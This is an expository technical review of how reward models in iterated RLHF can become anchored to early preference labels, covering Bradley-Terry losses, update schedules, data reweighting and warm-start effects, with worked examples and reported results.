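# Loss of plasticity in reward models retrained during online feedback

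## What a reward model is and how it is updated as feedback arrives

A reward model is a neural network that scores outputs or behaviours, and it learns from comparisons to score the preferred item higher. It is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, simulated robots and game-playing agents on goals that are hard to write as a formula. The model or agent trained to earn high scores is called the policy. In the simplest version of RLHF, developers fit the reward model once and then train the policy against it. In iterated RLHF, they repeatedly collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, update the reward model and train the policy again.

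Neural networks that train for a long time on changing data can lose plasticity, meaning they become less able to fit new data. A reward model in iterated RLHF trains on changing data because the policy that produces the outputs being compared keeps changing. If the reward model still mainly fits its earliest comparisons, the policy will train on rewards suited to outputs it no longer produces. Loss of plasticity is only one of several faults that could cause this.

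The name of the method varies. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat RLHF as the broad term and preference-based reinforcement learning (preference-based RL) as an older, narrower term for learning from relative judgements such as comparisons and rankings, but concede that the literature uses the two interchangeably. Researchers working on control tasks (simulated robots and video games) often use the older name for much the same loop.

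### Preference labels and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference label records which of two items a judge preferred. For a language model, the items are two responses to the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled learning from preferences up to deep networks, used video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. Judges could pick a clip, call a tie, or declare the pair impossible to compare, which excluded it from the dataset. Many experiments replace the human judge with a script that reads the true score of a game, or with a larger reward model.

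A comparison contains no score, so some rule has to connect the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives to items A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. When the items are clips, r is the sum of the scores over the clip's time steps.

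Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded labels more probable. The loss for a single label is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, that a judge prefers A. If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training will push the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

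The size of that push depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap. The magnitude of this slope equals the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge did not make. In the example, it is 0.27 if the judge chose A and 0.73 if the judge chose B. If the gap were 4, a label in favour of A would have a loss of only 0.018 and an equally small slope. Labels that the network already predicts with confidence barely change its weights, so a thousand old labels and a thousand new ones can change the weights by different amounts.

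The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. For this reason, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, rescaled their reward model's outputs every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. For the same reason, a higher average score from this round's reward model than from last round's is not by itself evidence that the policy has improved.

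### One round, then the next

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the cycle. It starts with policy 0, a chat model that has already learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Policy 0 writes two responses to each of a set of prompts. Judges label the pairs, and the developer fits the reward model to the labels. A reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of responses that score well. To keep the new policy π close to policy 0, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the score, proportional to log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities of response y to prompt x under the new policy and policy 0. The result is policy 1, which writes the pairs for the next round.

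The answers that judges compare can change between rounds. Suppose, for example, that half of policy 0's answers drift off the question. The first labels then mostly train the reward model to distinguish on-topic answers from off-topic ones, and training the policy against that reward model removes nearly all the off-topic answers. In round 2, the judges compare two answers that both stick to the question, one of which gets a date wrong. No label from round 1 bears directly on that choice. A reward model trained only on round 1 may still rank the two confidently, based on whatever features happened to accompany staying on topic.

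Later comparisons tend to differ from earlier ones, and the responses being compared tend to be closer in quality. Meta's annotators labeled pairs of responses in 14 weekly batches for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), and the share they rated as nearly equal rose sharply as stronger models wrote the responses.

A policy can move far from its starting point. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an average ratio π/π₀ above exp(25) during RLHF training, a factor of about 72 billion. The ratio can grow this large because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words). A response of 250 tokens reaches that ratio if each token becomes about 10 per cent more probable. A sample of policy 0's outputs would hardly ever contain such a response. In control tasks the starting policy is cruder. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their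 comparisons in the simulated-robot tasks from a policy with random weights, so the judges in those cases were comparing aimless movements.

More labels from round 1 would not necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues this formally. If a reward model is fitted to unlimited labels on the first policy's outputs, it becomes the best available approximation to human judgement on those outputs. Once the policy changes, different weights would approximate human judgement better on the new outputs. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. Misspecification here means that the network cannot represent human judgement exactly, and the argument depends on this assumption. If the network could, and the first policy's outputs covered a wide enough range, a perfect fit to them would also be accurate on later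 outputs.

Early labels are presumably still correct, since a judge would still prefer the answer that stays on the question. If a later policy began to drift off the question again, the reward model would rely on those labels to score its answers lower. So a developer has some reason to keep them, but also to worry about how much weight they carry.

### Four update schedules

When the labels from round k arrive, the developer chooses which weights to start from and which labels to train on. Combining these choices gives four schedules.

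| Schedule | Weights at the start of round k | Labels used in round k |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start on all labels | The original starting point | Rounds 1 to k |
| Fresh start on the newest labels only | The original starting point | Round k |
| Warm start on all labels | The reward model of round k−1 | Rounds 1 to k |
| Incremental update | The reward model of round k−1 | Round k |

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes both corners of this table. Its "periodic RLHF" is a fresh start on all labels. After every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, it resets the reward model to its initial weights and fits it to everything collected so far. Its "online RLHF" is an incremental update that adjusts the current weights after each batch of 64 comparisons. Over the pipeline's 200,000 training prompts, periodic RLHF makes about eight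 separate fits, while online RLHF makes 3,125 small updates to one network without ever resetting it. The amount of data in a "round" can therefore differ greatly between systems.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed "iterated online RLHF", in which developers mix new comparisons with the existing ones and train new reward models on the mixture. Each new reward model starts afresh and trains on all the labels. The paper warns that its use of "online" differs from the ordinary one. The word describes how the data is collected, not whether the reward model's weights carry over.

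A fresh start on all labels takes more computation every round. If each round adds n labels and the developer goes through the whole collection once per round, ten rounds mean processing 55n labels, compared with 10n if each round uses only its own. A fresh start on only the newest labels, which Wolf and colleagues call "take last", avoids this growth but loses all the information in earlier labels, since neither the dataset nor the weights carry over.

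Control research has mostly used warm starts. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) initialises the reward model once, adds each session's labels to a growing store, and continues training on random samples from the whole store. It then recomputes the rewards for all the agent's past experience with the updated model, so any fault in the model immediately affects all the data the agent learns from. Ibarz and colleagues follow the same pattern, with a fixed number of training batches per round.

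Some real systems also fall between the rows. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues kept training the same reward model, but only on the latest 3,000 labels. They said this gave new labels enough weight once the total had grown large, so concern about early labels dates back to the beginning of the method in its modern form. Wolf and colleagues describe another compromise, in which labels are sampled from each round to keep the dataset the same size.

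### What a fresh start restores

Restarting a small reward model, unlike restarting a language model, means giving it new random weights, so it must learn the task entirely from the labels it is then trained on. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots was this kind of network, with two layers of 64 units.

A reward model for text begins as a language model. Asghari and colleagues start with a model of about nine billion parameters that has already undergone pretraining (learning to predict a large body of text) and supervised fine-tuning. They replace its final part, which turns internal activity into predictions of the next token, with a "head" that has random weights and outputs one number. Dong and colleagues likewise replace the last layer of a fine-tuned model with a linear head. A fresh start returns the network to this state, erasing only what it learned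 from preference labels.

A language model loses far less than a small control network when it is restarted, because returning to the pretrained checkpoint preserves its general knowledge of text. But restarting may also restore less of its ability to learn. If long pretraining had already reduced that ability, the checkpoint would have the same reduction. Results from networks that start with random weights therefore can't be assumed to hold for language models.

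Reinitializing the reward model and training it on all labels also leaves the dataset unchanged. Reinitializing erases what the model learned from the round 1 labels, but the model learns from them again because they are still in the dataset.

### Effects that are easy to confuse

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name "primacy bias" to overfitting to early data that damages later learning. They described it in reinforcement learning agents, not in reward models. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023), which concerns networks that learn to simulate an agent's environment, excludes overfitting on a static dataset from the term. By that standard, a reward model that developers fit once can overfit badly without having primacy bias. The term does not identify a mechanism, and a reward model could rank the newest outputs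 poorly for any of several reasons.

Early-label weight is the share of the training signal that comes from labels collected in early rounds. It depends on the dataset and the loss, so it can affect even a network with nothing wrong with it. If it were a problem in a reward model, a model trained from scratch on all the labels would rank the newest outputs poorly, and would rank them better if the developer removed some of the old labels.

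The warm-start gap is how much less accurate a warm-started network is than one trained from a fresh start on the same data, measured on held-out labels that neither network trained on. For reward models, a gap would mean that a model that continued from last round's weights predicts fewer held-out judgements correctly than a model trained from scratch on the same labels.

Loss of plasticity concerns whether a network can fit new data. A reward model with this problem would get stuck at a higher loss on the newest labels than a model trained on them from a fresh start. The comparison with a fresh start is essential because later pairs are often harder to judge, which could by itself make the loss rise from round to round. Loss of plasticity can produce a warm-start gap, but a gap doesn't prove loss of plasticity, since two networks can fit their training labels equally well and still perform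 differently on new ones.

Catastrophic forgetting, the opposite of primacy bias, occurs when training on new data destroys earlier knowledge. An incrementally updated reward model that forgets in this way would start to misrank pairs from round 1 that it once ranked correctly. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) treats forgetting as a real risk and mixes first-iteration preference data into the later training set, on the hypothesis that the old data protects against forgetting but is less useful for tracking the improved policy. Mixing in old data to prevent forgetting may therefore give early labels more weight.

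In overoptimisation, the policy raises its reward-model score while its true quality stalls or falls. Scores would keep rising from one checkpoint to the next while judges saw no improvement. Any of the other conditions could make this worse, but it can also happen without them, when a sound reward model that fits all its labels has to score outputs unlike any that were labelled.

The question is whether a reward model updated over many rounds becomes anchored to its first labels and, if so, whether the cause is the makeup of the dataset, the starting weights, or a lost ability to learn. Few studies test this directly on reward models. In one of the few, *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset …*, Heo et al. (2026) identify overfitting to early feedback as a problem in simulated movement and manipulation tasks, and selectively reset the reward model to counter it.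 Much of the remaining evidence comes from agents and other networks whose training differs from a reward model's in at least one important respect. For example, many agents learn value estimates from targets that shift as the network changes, whereas a preference label stays fixed once a judge has given it.

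## How early labels keep their weight in a growing dataset

Early labels can dominate a reward model's training loss because there are many of them, or because training has passed over them more often.

### How often each label is used

Suppose that five rounds add 100 labels each, and after every round the developer continues training from the current weights, going once through all the labels collected so far. By the end, the network has processed round 1 labels five times, round 2 labels four times and round 5 labels once. Round 1 therefore supplies 5 of the 15 sets of 100 labels processed, or 33 per cent, and round 5 supplies 1, or 7 per cent. If the developer instead trained once from a fresh start on all 500 labels, each round would supply 20 per cent.

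The imbalance grows if the developer fixes the number of training steps per round instead of the number of passes. *B-Pref* (2021), a widely used framework for preference-based RL, draws random minibatches from the whole label store, as PEBBLE does. With a fixed number of minibatches per round, round 1 labels make up all the examples drawn in the first round, half in the second and a third in the third. Their share over five rounds is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or 46 per cent.

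| Labels from | One fresh start | Warm starts, one pass per round | Warm starts, fixed number of minibatches per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20% | 33% | 46% |
| Round 2 | 20% | 27% | 26% |
| Round 3 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Round 4 | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| Round 5 | 20% | 7% | 4% |

These shares exaggerate the lasting advantage of early labels. During the fifth round, even a warm-started network trains on every label equally often. If that training runs until the loss stops falling, and only one set of scores gives the lowest loss, the earlier passes don't affect the final scores. They matter when the developer stops training sooner, or when the starting weights lead the network to a different solution.

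### Where conflicting labels settle

The number of labels matters however long training runs. Suppose judges label the same kind of pair *a* times in favour of one item and *b* times in favour of the other, where "the same kind" means that the reward model has no feature that distinguishes the two groups. For example, judges might prefer longer answers in the early rounds because short ones tend to break off halfway, then prefer shorter answers once every answer is complete. If length is the only relevant feature the model has learned, it must give both groups the same score gap.

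Call that gap m, counted as positive when the model favours the early winner. The total loss is

L(m) = a ln(1 + exp(−m)) + b ln(1 + exp(m))

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, at 1/(1 + exp(−m)) = a/(a + b), or m = ln(a/b). With 400 early labels and 100 late ones, m is ln 4, about 1.39, and the model predicts the early winner with a probability of 80 per cent. The order of the labels makes no difference because the loss is a sum. A policy trained on these scores will keep writing long answers. If each round adds 100 late labels, the two counts will be equal after three more rounds, and the late winner will score higher after a fourth.

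Early labels keep their weight even though a confident model responds strongly to labels that contradict it. Suppose the model's score gap had reached 4 before the late labels arrived. (While the labels are unanimous, the best gap is infinite, so the model's gap grows until training stops.) At a gap of 4, each agreeing label pulls on the gap with a strength of 0.018 and each contradicting label with 0.982, about 55 times as much. The 100 late labels together pull with a strength of 98, and the 400 early ones with 7.

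The gap therefore shrinks quickly at first, but as it does, the model fits the early labels less well and their pull grows. At a gap of 2, the early labels pull with 48 and the late ones with 88. At 1.39, both pull with 80 and the gap stops moving. The model's confidence in the early winner has dropped from 98 to 80 per cent, but the model still ranks it first.

A developer watching the loss on the late labels would see it fall from 4.02 to 1.61 and then stall, still well above the 0.69 the model would get by always predicting even odds. The dataset causes the stall, since a newly initialized network trained on the same 500 labels would stall at the same value, but the developer could mistake it for a network losing its ability to learn.

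### When old labels should keep their weight

Many old labels don't conflict with new ones. For instance, once a reward model has fitted the labels about staying on the question, those labels produce almost no gradient, so they do little to stop the model from learning from later labels about getting dates right.

Even where labels do conflict, a Bradley-Terry prediction of 80 per cent is right if judges disagree four to one regardless of when they gave their labels. In that case, discarding the 400 oldest of the 500 labels would only make the estimate noisier, raising its standard error from about 2 percentage points to 4. Old labels should get less weight when they imply something false about the policy's current outputs, and age alone is a poor guide to that.

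### Which comparisons reach the judge

New labels can't correct how a reward model scores current behaviour if they are also about old behaviour. Many control agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and developers often choose the clips for judges from it too. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the chosen clips often show behaviour that the current policy hardly ever produces.

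In the simplest demonstration by Hu and colleagues, an agent has to cross a square from one corner to the other. A scripted judge answers eight queries in total, each comparing two clips of five steps. They ran PEBBLE, the warm-start method described earlier, with three ways of choosing clips: at random from the whole buffer, by disagreement among several reward models, and from the most recent behaviour. The random and disagreement-based choices typically fell outside the region the agent was then visiting. The agent learned substantially better with recent clips.

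A short derivation supports the idea. If the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour is at most ε, and the agent's own error in estimating long-run reward is at most α, then the total error in estimating the policy's value is at most ε/(1 − γ) + α. The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, which Hu and colleagues used, a reward error of ε can add up to 100ε to the total. The bound does not include errors on behaviour that the policy never produces. However, it applies only to evaluating the current policy. To improve that policy, the reward model must also score behaviour that the policy has not yet adopted.

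Developers make a small practical change by choosing clips only from the last few trajectories, usually ten. The full method, QPA, also draws half of the agent's training data from recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter ones. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five runs with scripted judges. The door-unlocking figures are success rates in per cent.

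| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Quadruped, running, 600 | 167 ± 149 | 404 ± 100 | 660 ± 129 |
| Quadruped, running, 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Humanoid, standing, 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 79 ± 89 | 503 ± 86 |
| Humanoid, standing, 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
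| Door unlocking, 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 ± 0 |

For the quadruped, the advantage is much larger with fewer labels, which makes sense if the benefit comes from not wasting them. The door result is weak evidence because there were only five runs and the spreads are wide.

Hu and colleagues tested QPA's method of choosing clips on its own by adding only that method to PEBBLE on three tasks. The selected clips became far more probable under the current policy, and the agents' scores rose considerably. Drawing 20 or 50 per cent of queries from the whole buffer lowered performance. QPA also beat PEBBLE on a running task with 100 labels from two human judges.

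These experiments trained real reward models, but they measured the agent's score, not the reward model's accuracy on current behaviour. QPA still trains the reward model on random samples from all stored comparisons, so the experiments did not change the weight of old labels. The method changes which behaviour the new labels cover. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods, which compare only the current policy's behaviour, do not have this problem. Iterated RLHF for language models is usually on-policy in this sense, because the newest policy generates the pairs. Heo et al. likewise attribute the weak results of many query strategies to clips that the current policy would rarely produce.

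Querying only recent behaviour has a drawback. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) observe in *DAPPER* that clips from a single policy lack variety, so a judge can tell fewer pairs apart. When a judge has to guess, a and b are nearly equal, ln(a/b) is close to zero, and the reward model learns almost nothing from the pair. Hu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. A buffer of 50 trajectories removed the benefit on the quadruped running task, while a very small buffer could yield pairs too similar to be informative.

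Proximal policy exploration tries to get variety without going back to old behaviour. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models reliably judge behaviour like that in the label store, but judge unfamiliar behaviour that the policy reaches by exploring less reliably. Errors just beyond the policy's current behaviour do the most direct harm, because the next update moves the policy there.

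Their method sends the agent to explore poorly sampled regions near its current behaviour and selects queries from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. In continuous control tasks, it made better use of both labels and agent experience than the baselines did. In an earlier workshop version, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu (2024) also reported that encouraging diverse feedback made better use of labels. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' results if distance from the current policy is harmful but variety itself is not.

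### Weighting data by age

A developer can also give old data less weight without changing the queries. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose this in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* for agents' value networks, which predict how much reward an agent will collect in future. They trace loss of plasticity to two mechanisms. One is a change in the network itself, and the other, which their method targets, comes from the growth of the dataset.

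After k equal additions to a dataset, its average loss is (k − 1)/k times the average on the old data plus 1/k times the average on the newest addition. If training starts from the weights that minimised the old loss, the slope on the old data is zero, so the starting slope is 1/k times the slope on the new data, plus a term for any change in the training targets. New data therefore produces a weaker initial signal as k grows. Wu and colleagues argue that this can leave a network stuck near saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum.

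Most of this derivation carries over to reward models because the cross-entropy loss on preference labels is also an average over the data. The term for changing targets disappears, since preference labels stay fixed. The assumption about the starting point is more restrictive. A warm start satisfies it if the developer trained the previous reward model to its minimum, but only roughly if training stopped earlier. A fresh start doesn't satisfy it, although the newest round still makes up only 1/k of the dataset.

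The consequences are less certain. A small starting slope affects how fast training moves, not where the minimum lies. Common optimisers such as Adam, which Wu and colleagues used, also rescale their steps by the recent size of the gradient, so a gradient one-tenth as large need not mean steps one-tenth as large. The 1/k effect therefore concerns the weight of early labels rather than a lost ability to learn.

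The remedy, sample weight decay, gives a data point collected t steps ago the weight max(w_min, 1 − t/T) and draws it for training with probability proportional to that weight. In the humanoid tasks, T was 80,000 steps and w_min was 0.1, so the weight fell linearly for 72,000 steps and then stayed at 0.1. Across three agent algorithms, on simulated robots and Atari games, this raised the interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of runs) by 13.7 to 30.1 per cent. On a humanoid running task, the gain was largest, at 30.1 per cent, with five updates per new data point, the highest replay ratio tested. Reversing the rule to favour old data made performance worse than under uniform sampling and shrank the gradients.

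The results for other decay curves are harder to interpret. On the humanoid running task, linear decay scored 229, uniform sampling 190, exponential decay 187 and squared decay 133. Wu and colleagues conclude that forgetting too aggressively disrupts learning. But their exponential rule had a time constant of 1. If its unit is one step, as in the linear rule, nearly all the data has the minimum weight and the rule is effectively uniform sampling, which would explain the almost identical score. In a separate test, linear decay over only 20,000 steps still scored between 218 and 241. That discards old data faster than squared decay over 80,000 steps would, so speed alone may not explain squared decay's low score.

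None of these experiments involved a reward model, but the earlier example shows what age weights would do to one. If the five rounds have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, round 5 supplies 33 per cent of the training signal and round 1 only 7 per cent, the reverse of their exposure shares under repeated warm starts. The 400 early labels from rounds 1 to 4 then count as 200, so the best gap falls from ln 4 to ln 2 and the prediction for the early winner falls from 80 to 67 per cent. These weights reduce the influence of the early labels, but the early winner still ranks first. To reverse the ranking, the early labels would need an average weight below a quarter.

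Unequal weights also reduce the effective amount of data. The 500 weighted labels carry about as much information as 409 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). That loss matters little for an agent with a million stored steps, but it may hurt a reward model trained on a few hundred human judgements.

### Weighting labels by relevance

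Age is only a stand-in for what the developer cares about, which is whether a label concerns the kind of output that the policy now produces. For a language model, the developer can calculate this directly, because the model assigns a probability to every response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses these probabilities to reweight the original labels, without collecting new ones. The weight of a labelled pair is

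w = [π(A) π(B)] / [π₀(A) π₀(B)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the two responses, A and B. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write count for more. With unlimited data, the weighted loss equals the loss on labels for the current policy's own outputs. The paper's method alternates between fitting a reward model with these weights and training the policy until it stops improving.

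A small demonstration showed the effect on a reward model with four hidden units. The policy chose points on a plane with a bumpy reward surface, which the model was far too small to represent in full. As the policy moved, the model became less accurate at ranking pairs of the policy's current choices. Refitting with importance weights restored accuracy near the policy, and three such stages brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary training stalled.

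The language-model experiments used about 278,000 labelled pairs, with a larger reward model standing in for the human judge. On a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time with standard RLHF and 73.6 per cent with three stages of the new method, averaged over three runs. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, tested in a single run, the win rate rose from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four points. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead of the larger reward model, the new method raised the summarisation win rate from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

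The weights may explain little of this. Raw importance weights vary enormously, and the paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest one. The language-model experiments therefore capped each raw weight at 10 and raised the result to the power of 0.001. With those settings, a pair that the current policy is exp(50) times more likely to produce gets a weight of 1.002, and one that it is exp(50) times less likely to produce gets 0.95. In the example of 400 labels against 100, weights in that range would move the prediction by less than one percentage point.

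The method also penalises the policy for its distance from the previous stage's policy instead of from policy 0. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6 per cent of the time, standard training with the new penalty 67.5 per cent, and the full three-stage method 71.7 per cent. So about two-thirds of the gain came without any change to the reward model. The comparison doesn't include a second reward model fitted without weights, so the remaining four points could come from the refitting or from chance.

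Importance weighting also can't supply information that the labels lack. If very few early pairs resemble what the policy now writes, the weighted fit depends on a handful of labels. The method requires the probability of each response under the policy that wrote it. In iterated RLHF, where several policies have contributed to the dataset, the developer would have to keep those policies or record the probabilities when the responses are generated. The paper's experiments used labels from only one policy, and the paper leaves datasets from several policies to future work.

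## What changes when training continues from the previous weights

Choosing different queries or reweighting labels changes the loss that a reward model minimises. The starting weights don't change that loss, so they can affect the finished model only if training on the same labels can produce different final weights.

### When the start cannot matter

Suppose a developer freezes a language model and trains only a linear head on top of it. The frozen part turns each prompt and response into a fixed list of numbers φ, called features, and the score is r = θ·φ, where θ holds the head's weights. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, analyse reward models of this kind. Write z = φ(A) − φ(B) for the difference between two responses, and p for the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers A. With y equal to 1 if the judge chose A and 0 otherwise, the loss on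 the label has

slope (p − y)z and curvature p(1 − p)zzᵀ

The curvature along a direction v is p(1 − p)(v·z)², which is never negative, so the total loss is convex and has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. But if no labelled pair differs in some direction, the loss is constant along it, and training leaves the head's starting weights in that direction unchanged.

An L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², removes the flat region at the bottom of the loss by adding λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the loss strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum. (If two settings of θ shared the lowest loss, the setting halfway between them would have a lower one.) Training then reaches the same head from any starting weights, provided it runs until it reaches the minimum.

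For such a model, the four update schedules give only two distinct results. A warm start on all labels matches a fresh start on all labels, and an incremental update matches a fresh start on the newest labels, so it retains nothing from the older ones. A developer who wants to keep old information without the old labels has to build it into the loss. Li and colleagues add a quadratic penalty for moving θ away from its current value, which is steeper in directions where the loss on past labels had more curvature. Their method processes each label once, so its total computation grows in proportion to the number of labels T, while refitting after every new label takes on the order of T² log T computation.

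### How ordinary training breaks the guarantee

Training may stop before it reaches the minimum. In a direction with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining influence of the starting weights by about 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1 and h is 0.01, about 37 per cent of that influence is left after 1,000 steps.

A decaying learning rate can make the remaining influence of the earlier weights permanent. If the rate falls by 3 per cent after every epoch (one pass through the data), even endless training would amount to only about 33 epochs at the initial rate. Labels that arrive after 70 epochs can draw on only 12 per cent of that total, and labels that arrive after 140 epochs on 1.4 per cent. The order of the labels then affects even the frozen-feature model, which has only one minimum, because the remaining steps are too small to reach it.

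When the features are also trained, the loss no longer has a single minimum. In the score r = u·v·x, for example, the weights u and v multiply each other. If judges prefer items with a higher x, the settings u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 fit the labels equally well, but the setting halfway between them, u = v = 0, gives every item the same score. The first two settings make identical predictions, but in a large network, two solutions can agree on every training label and disagree about new pairs. The starting weights influence which solution training finds.

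### Training on half the data first

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) measured the effect in image classifiers. They split each dataset at random into two halves, trained a network to convergence on one half, and then continued training it on both. A second network trained on both halves from random weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out images for networks trained with the Adam optimiser. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers.

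| Network and dataset | After the first half | Warm start on all data | Fresh start on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| 18-layer ResNet, SVHN | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 67.5 | 69.4 | 76.7 |
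| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-100 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression, SVHN | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, adding the second half of the data raised accuracy by 7.5 points for a ResNet trained from scratch and by 3.9 points for one that continued from its previous weights. The three-layer network gained almost nothing from the added data when it continued from its previous weights. For logistic regression, which has a convex loss, the gap between the two approaches was at most 0.9 points with either of the two optimisers that Ash and Adams tried, much as the convexity argument predicts.

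The split was random, so the first half contained no outdated labels, and both networks finished training on the same dataset. The weight given to early labels therefore can't explain the gap. If the result carries over, a warm start could hurt a reward model even when the policy and the judges' standards don't change.

When Ash and Adams supplied CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images and trained a ResNet to convergence after each batch, the warm-started network fell further behind the one trained from scratch as data accumulated. Warm starting reduced accuracy more when the first portion of the data was smaller. Continuing from a checkpoint trained on the first half of the data for even a few epochs lowered the final accuracy.

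### A perfect fit with worse predictions

In a demonstration with ResNets on CIFAR-10, the warm-started and freshly started networks both reached the highest possible training accuracy. The warm-started network could therefore still fit new data, but it performed worse than the freshly started one on unseen images.

Something similar could happen in a reward model. Suppose judges prefer the longer answer in 90 of the first 100 pairs, and the shorter answer in the other ten, where the longer one contains a factual error. A network can fit these labels by scoring length and memorising ten exceptions. If the next 400 pairs include many more factual errors, a model trained from scratch on all 500 will probably learn to detect them, because that one feature lowers the loss on many labels. A model that continues training from its previous weights might just memorise more exceptions. Both models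 could fit every training label, but only the one that detects factual errors would rank new pairs correctly.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish the warm-start problem, which concerns test performance, from loss of plasticity, which researchers generally measure on training data. They trained agents to collect jewels in small mazes and added 100 mazes to the training set each round. Earlier rounds somewhat improved the training performance of agents that kept their weights, but these agents scored worse on unseen mazes than agents that started each round with new weights.

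Methods that keep a network trainable may not help it generalise to new data. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, restored the agents' training performance but had inconsistent effects on unseen mazes. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) examined classifiers trained first on a subset of the data with noisy labels, then on the full dataset with clean labels. Common methods for keeping these networks trainable also had limited benefits for generalisation.

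### The fixes that failed

Ash and Adams tested three regularisers on the CIFAR-10 ResNet: an L2 penalty, a penalty on confident predictions, and adversarial training (which adds deliberately misleading inputs). They tried each at four strengths, and the warm-started network was always less accurate than the freshly started one, by 2.4 to 8.8 percentage points. The strongest L2 penalty raised the warm-started network's accuracy to 63.9 per cent, well above the roughly 55 per cent that a fresh start reached with little regularisation, but a fresh start with the same penalty reached 72.7 per cent.

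In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), networks trained for 100 epochs on half the data and then 100 more on all of it. With an L2 penalty, most of the smaller warm-started networks beat networks trained from scratch, although the larger VGG-16 gained no advantage. The choice of baseline may explain why this result appears to contradict Ash and Adams. Their warm start with the strongest L2 penalty also beat a fresh start without a penalty, so the two results are compatible if the networks trained from scratch in the 2025 paper had no penalty either. A penalty can improve a warm-started network even if the starting weights still affect its performance.

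Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates across the stages of training, and some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones. Those networks took about as long to train as a fresh start, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so training had in effect erased the warm start. Adding random noise to the weights also made training slower. The largest amount of noise brought accuracy to 54.4 per cent, close to the 55.2 per cent of a fresh start, but training took 165 minutes instead of 34.

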